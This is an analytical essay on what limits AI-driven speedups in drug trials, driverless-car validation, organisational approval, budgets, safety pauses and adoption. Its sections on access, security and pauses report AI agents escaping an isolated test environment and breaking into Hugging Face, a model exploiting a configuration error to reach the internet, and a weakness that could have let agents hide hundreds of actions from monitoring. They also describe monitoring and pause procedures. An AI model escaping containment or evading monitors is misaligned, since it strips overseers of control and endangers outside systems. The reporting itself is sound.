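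If the Phase I success rate rose from 47% to 75% and the other rates stayed the same, the total would fall from 52 trial-years to 43, but companies would still have to take about seven drugs into Phase II for each approval. Phase I mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug. Most of the AI-enabled programmes aim a new molecule at a target biologists already knew, and a well-designed molecule may be safe and still do nothing for the disease if the target is wrong.

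The failure rate has also stayed high despite earlier improvements in technology. *Need for NAMs*, a review of 25 publications on drugs that entered trials from 1963 onwards, is part of a debate about whether animal tests are to blame. *Six decades of evidence*, which defends the review, puts the failure rate at between 80% and 91% throughout and attributes about 77% of reported failures to biological causes. A critic of the review places more of the blame on how companies choose to run their trials. If biology is the main cause, AI would have to get better at predicting what happens in the human body, which is harder than designing a molecule that fits a protein.

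Choosing the right patients can also help. Wong and colleagues found that programmes were almost twice as likely to succeed (10.3% against 5.5%) when companies used a biomarker, such as a gene variant, to select patients. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* credits biomarkers with raising Pfizer's Phase II success rate from 19% to 53%. These comparisons aren't randomised, and diseases with good biomarkers are often ones that scientists already understood better. Still, AI is well suited to finding patterns in patient data that predict who will respond.

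### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to overcome much of this. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct experiments by controlling equipment or instructing people.

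Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talent could produce them at least ten times as fast, because the same few people often make several of them, and many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

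Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, and lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing, and thinking harder can't replace it.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the need to avoid harm.
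- The laws of physics are absolute.

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. There is good statistical support for this. In a standard trial with two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

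n = 16 × (spread between patients / difference between groups)²

A trial needs about 256 people per group if the drug improves a score by a quarter of the typical spread between patients, but only about 64 if the drug works twice as well. Recruiting for the smaller trial is much faster, but each participant still has to stay until the effect appears, and a small trial can miss rare side effects.

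Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months to win approval, and assumes that future drugs could take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts for each disease. Three one-year attempts fit easily into 5 to 10 years, but if each attempt takes 10 years, as it does today, a single one fills the whole period, and most of the new treatments would arrive later, even if the discoveries behind them came on time. The COVID-19 vaccines were an unusually favourable case because the virus was spreading so fast that trials could count enough infections within months, and because governments paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew the vaccines worked.

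The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will slow it more than Amodei expects. He argues this only briefly, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Development times rose in 2025, which fits his view, but no AI system clearly met Amodei's definition of powerful AI at the time.

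McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, objects that many of the obstacles are physical and that AI doesn't yet have the data to get around them. Biologists often have to test whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium because they can't predict it. McCarty thinks AI will speed up biology, but that people first need faster experiments and better measurements to train it on. This weakens Amodei's claim about timing more than his claim about what is possible, since powerful AI could help invent those measurements. McCarty leaves clinical trials aside, so the delays he describes are in addition to those from testing drugs on people.

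Liang thinks the novelty bottleneck would allow a total of 5 to 10 years, but not one of months. The model covers only thinking, so clinical trials would add to its estimate.

A participant in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious and sees no reason why AI should stop at the level of the best humans. Amodei answers that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns once other factors limit progress. He is probably right about drug trials. An AI system far more capable than any human scientist might find a working drug on the first try and save many years of failed trials, but regulators would still want to see how the drug affects patients over time.

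### Shorter trials and quicker decisions

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate outcome, an early sign that stands in for what patients care about. Rentosertib's Phase III trial does this by measuring lung capacity. A trial that waited to see whether patients lived longer would need more people or more time. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets some drugs for serious diseases reach patients based on a surrogate outcome, provided the company confirms the benefit later.

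Surrogates can mislead, though. In the late 1980s, researchers tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, believing this would save lives. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more of the patients who took them died. AI could search medical records for better surrogates, but researchers would still have to follow patients long enough to check that the early sign predicts the final outcome. For ageing, which Amodei singles out, that could take decades unless records from past studies already show whether it does.

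Adaptive trials save time by changing course according to rules set in advance. Suppose a team wants to test four drugs with 100 patients in each group. Four separate trials, each with its own placebo group, need 800 patients. One trial with a shared placebo group needs 500, or only 400 if the team drops the two weakest drugs halfway through. At the same overall rate of recruitment, enrolling 400 patients would take half as long as enrolling the 800 for separate trials.

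Adaptive trials work best when results arrive quickly. If recruitment takes 16.3 months and each patient's outcome takes a year, only the patients who joined in the first 4.3 months, about a quarter of the total, have a full result when the last patient joins. This leaves the team little chance to drop a drug early, so an adaptive trial for a slow disease may also need a surrogate outcome.

Regulators are also trying to decide faster. In 2025 the FDA announced a voucher scheme that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. Roland notes that the agency has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer. These changes could help, but saving 10 months would cut the 14.5 years from discovery to approval by only about 6%. Regulators could save more time by accepting good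 surrogate endpoints, or by letting companies prepare the next phase before the last one ends. Both options raise the risk of spending money on a drug that fails, and relying on surrogates also risks giving patients a drug that doesn't work.

### Driverless cars

Automated driving has a similar problem, but its evidence comes from miles on the road. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. Deaths are so rare that a company has to drive a very long way to show that its cars cause fewer. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is

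P(no deaths) = e^(−r × m)

To show with 95% confidence that its cars are safer than a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company needs about 250 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. One death raises the requirement to nearly 400 million miles, even if the cars are safer.

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would need four and a half years to cover 250 million miles. A fleet of 10,000 would need five and a half months. In a drug trial, by contrast, adding patients doesn't shorten a year of treatment. Injuries are more than 50 times as common as deaths, so a company can show a lower injury rate after a few million miles. Injuries then serve as a surrogate outcome for deaths, with the same weakness as surrogates in drug trials, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare but fatal mistake.

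A company needs a large fleet on public roads to collect miles quickly, and it needs permission to run one. In the United States, states set most of the rules, and companies open their services city by city. California requires a permit from one state agency to run cars without a driver and a permit from another to charge passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but didn't open it to everyone in San Francisco until 2024. A good record in Phoenix is useful but incomplete evidence for San Francisco, which has steeper hills, thicker fog and more pedestrians.

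Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year.

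Faster software development could make the safety evidence for self-driving cars harder to interpret. If agents help a company release new driving software every week, most of the miles its cars have driven were with older versions. The company can replay old journeys and simulated accidents to check that the new version handles them at least as well, which takes hours instead of years. But a simulation includes only the situations that a person or program put in it. The company can find the others only by driving the new version on real roads.

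## Approval, coordination and adoption inside organisations

Most research results and software changes never go before an outside regulator, but people inside the organisation still have to approve them, pay for them and persuade colleagues to use them. Agents can do some of this work but also create more of it.

### Decisions that need a person

Organisations reserve some decisions for particular people so that someone is accountable for the outcome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such decision, which is whether to pause work when an agent may be breaking security rules. Software checks a model's internal activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects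 those staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The AI investigators spare people from reading everything, but more agents also mean more alarms. If one agent-hour in 10,000 sets off a serious alarm, 1,000 agents running around the clock would give staff two or three alarms a day, and 10,000 agents would give them one an hour. Because OpenAI's rule is to stop when in doubt, a shortage of staff to handle them would then slow the research.

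### Access, security and legal review

Agents depend on people to give them access to data and systems. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). OpenAI shut down the service that ran agents' code during training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It then reviewed research workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Four weeks later, many were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety research given priority.

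Capable agents had made that review necessary, and they also helped with the next one. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Nobody ran the same search with people alone, so it's unclear how much time the agents saved.

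The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes.

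Lawyers and security teams often worry about what staff send to an outside AI provider. In 2023 Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools from company devices after engineers pasted in confidential code. A ban is quick to impose but removes the speedup. Reviewing each use takes longer, and the number of requests grows as more teams want to connect agents to customer data. An agent can fill in the security questionnaire or compare a supplier's contract with company policy, but the lawyer still has to be satisfied before signing off.

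### Budgets for AI use

Software used to cost far less than employing the person who used it. At OpenAI, the median researcher uses $600 of model time a day, or about $130,000 over 220 working days. Researchers in the top tenth would each use more than $1.5 million over the same period. Few managers elsewhere can approve such sums on their own.

A team that uses up its AI budget by June has to wait for more money, however fast its agents are. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2026) cites two companies with high computing costs. Uber's technology chief reported that running models had used up the entire AI budget for 2026 before the middle of the year. A vice-president at Nvidia said that computing for agents cost more than the people on his team.

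One in five respondents to a McKinsey survey said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, according to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*. Lider's *AI sve više ulazi u kompanije, ali još ne donosi očekivanu zaradu* reports that 28% of the respondents worked for organisations that spend more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI.

In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. This avoids negotiating with a supplier, but the organisation then has to maintain the software itself.

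### Coordination between teams

OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less help. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support have declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Researchers get answers sooner, and specialists have time for other work. One team, for example, stopped holding office hours and now spends the time improving its systems.

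A specialist who hears the same question from three teams may notice a common fault that nobody will spot if three agents answer the teams separately. One employee quoted by Anthropic misses the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other and calls each lost request "a lost bid for human collaboration".

At Anthropic, coordination has also become harder in another way. Staff working with capable models have produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Agents make it cheap to start a project, but people still have to find time to finish it. A rule from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the effect on cycle time when the workload is steady:

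Average cycle time = projects in progress / projects finished per month

A department with 20 open projects that finishes 10 a month takes an average of two months on each. If agents help it finish 15 a month but also lead it to keep 60 open, the average rises to four months. The department then finishes 50% more projects each month, but each takes twice as long. It could avoid this by limiting how many projects it starts, which again requires somebody to turn some down.

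### Retraining

People need time to learn how to work with agents. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, most of the gain built up gradually, so a measurement after the first month would have missed most of it.

An innovation manager at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, told Boussaid and colleagues that change management accounts for about 70% of success and technology for only 20–30%. These figures are his impression from experience, not measurements. He and two of the other three interviewees also co-wrote the paper.

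Agents can help people move between jobs by explaining unfamiliar code and procedures. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But people have to change some of their habits with every new model. Someone who learned last year to give an agent small, detailed tasks may now be leaving much of its ability unused.

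### Safety pauses

Companies sometimes slow down on purpose. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives scores. On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. OpenAI says meeting new security standards caused "great cost and delays".

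On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that, of every 100 GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models had been using about 25 and other models about 75. The Astra-class models lost about 15 and the others gained about 13, so the total fell by only 2.

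The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* takes this as a sign of how little a restriction achieves, even in a company that wants it to work. That is too harsh if the aim was to keep a potentially dangerous model in a secure environment, which doesn't require leaving chips idle. But restricting one model clearly isn't enough to slow AI progress as a whole.

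The 85% figure also covers only reinforcement learning and only the August restriction. The July shutdown had already sharply reduced the computing used for this kind of training, and most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August were tests of the new safeguards. Researchers may also have learned less from the other models than they would have from Astra.

Some of the slowdown is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If the supply of chips for running agents is fixed, the company can do only 1 / 1.2, or about 83%, as much agent work as it could without monitoring.

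KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply similar standards. OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a new model.

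Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic say the companies are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use rather than release them, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If they do, agents could keep speeding up research at the two companies while everyone else works with older models.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says no incident prompted the delay, and that it has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some but not all of the delay.

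Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait delays research only slightly at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 9% faster, which is the earlier estimate for one extra point on the capability index, work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 14 / 1.09 = 12.8 days with the new one, a difference of about 1.2 days.

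| Waiting period | Delay if the new model makes research 9% faster | Delay if it makes research 50% faster | Maximum generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.2 days | 4.7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 5 days | 20 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 7.4 days | 30 days | 4 |

The last column is for a hypothetical case in which each generation helps build the next and training takes no time. A 14-day wait would hardly slow a company that releases a few models a year, but it would prevent a runaway loop from producing a new generation every day.

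Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI developers to stop the race altogether, thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too weak a measure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that a runaway loop might need six more generations of Claude, so the waits would add up to only 84 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects calls for a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But that is not a reason to wait 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 he recommends. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and may extend it.

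### What adoption surveys measure

Outside the AI companies, many organisations are still working out where to use agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports McKinsey's latest survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

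Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive personally, only 37% said it had made any positive contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* cites earlier research by Accenture, another consultancy, which found that companies were changing their processes more slowly than they were adopting AI.

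A small gain is also hard to see in a company's accounts. Suppose a company spends 40% of its revenue on staff, a fifth of them use agents, and those people save 10% of their time. The saving is worth 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8% of revenue, before the cost of the agents. It raises profits only if the company hires fewer people or sells more. An executive could easily miss a change that small amid normal changes in sales, so a company that reports "no effect" in a survey may have had a small one.

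Diario TI also describes a working paper based on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Capable agents didn't exist for most of that time.

The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of firms, most of them small. It used to ask whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services during the past two weeks, and the share answering yes rose from about 4% in 2023 to about 10% in 2025. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, including tasks such as marketing and accounts. The share jumped to between 17% and 18%, mostly because of the new wording, so the two series can't be read as one trend.

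On the new question alone, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If it keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 50% in a little under five years. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it could do so in about three and a half. But a firm counts as a user even if one employee asks a chatbot one question, so these projections don't show how much of the work AI will do.

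### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but diffusion is limited by how quickly people, companies and institutions can change. Narayanan and Kapoor think a better model doesn't raise that limit much.

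They also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only an estimated 0.5–3.5% of working hours. AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. A hospital with this experience will reasonably want a long trial before it trusts the next tool.

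The main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners arranged the machines around the shaft, often on several floors. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, new routines and workers with different skills.

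The economic historian Paul David traced this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. Their share reached half about two decades later, and productivity surged in the 1920s. The delay was partly because owners had little reason to tear down factories that still worked, and because electricity was expensive in many places until utilities grew.

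### Could agents shorten the delay?

One reply is that agents can do much of the adaptation themselves. An agent can write the code that connects two old databases, convert their records and test the result, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. Companies also don't need a new building to start using agents. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had built software instead of buying it, which is some evidence that agents can help with adaptation. Among the 6% of respondents whose organisations gain most from AI, almost half had done so, compared with 31% of the rest. Those organisations also redesign whole processes more often, as factory owners eventually did. But companies with good engineers and managers may simply do better at all of these things.

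Agents can't do all the work of adoption, because much of it consists of decisions about people, such as who may see which data, who is responsible for an error and whose job changes when the old process ends. Those decisions took up much of the time in OpenAI's summer review, even though the company had some of the world's best agents and strong reasons to hurry.

The other reply is that new companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, with no old process to convert. Anthropic claims that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, but offers no supporting data. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-documented examples of such companies. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, which implies a large gain within a year, though far less than tenfold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's acceleration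 in 2026 mainly to computing power and long-term investment in research, and to a lesser extent to automation.

McKinsey's flat 22% for smaller organisations is weak evidence against this reply. A small company should find it easier to reorganise, but the category includes any organisation with revenue up to $1 billion, and most of those existed long before agents did. The survey doesn't report separately on companies founded in the past two or three years.

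Even very efficient newcomers need time to replace established companies. If they gain three percentage points of a market each year, they will need about 17 years to win half of it. They could grow much faster in software, where a customer can switch products in a day. A new hospital or bank needs licences, buildings and the trust of people who already have a doctor or an account. For those industries, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is plausible. For software and desk research, the changes at AI companies in 2026 make it look too slow.
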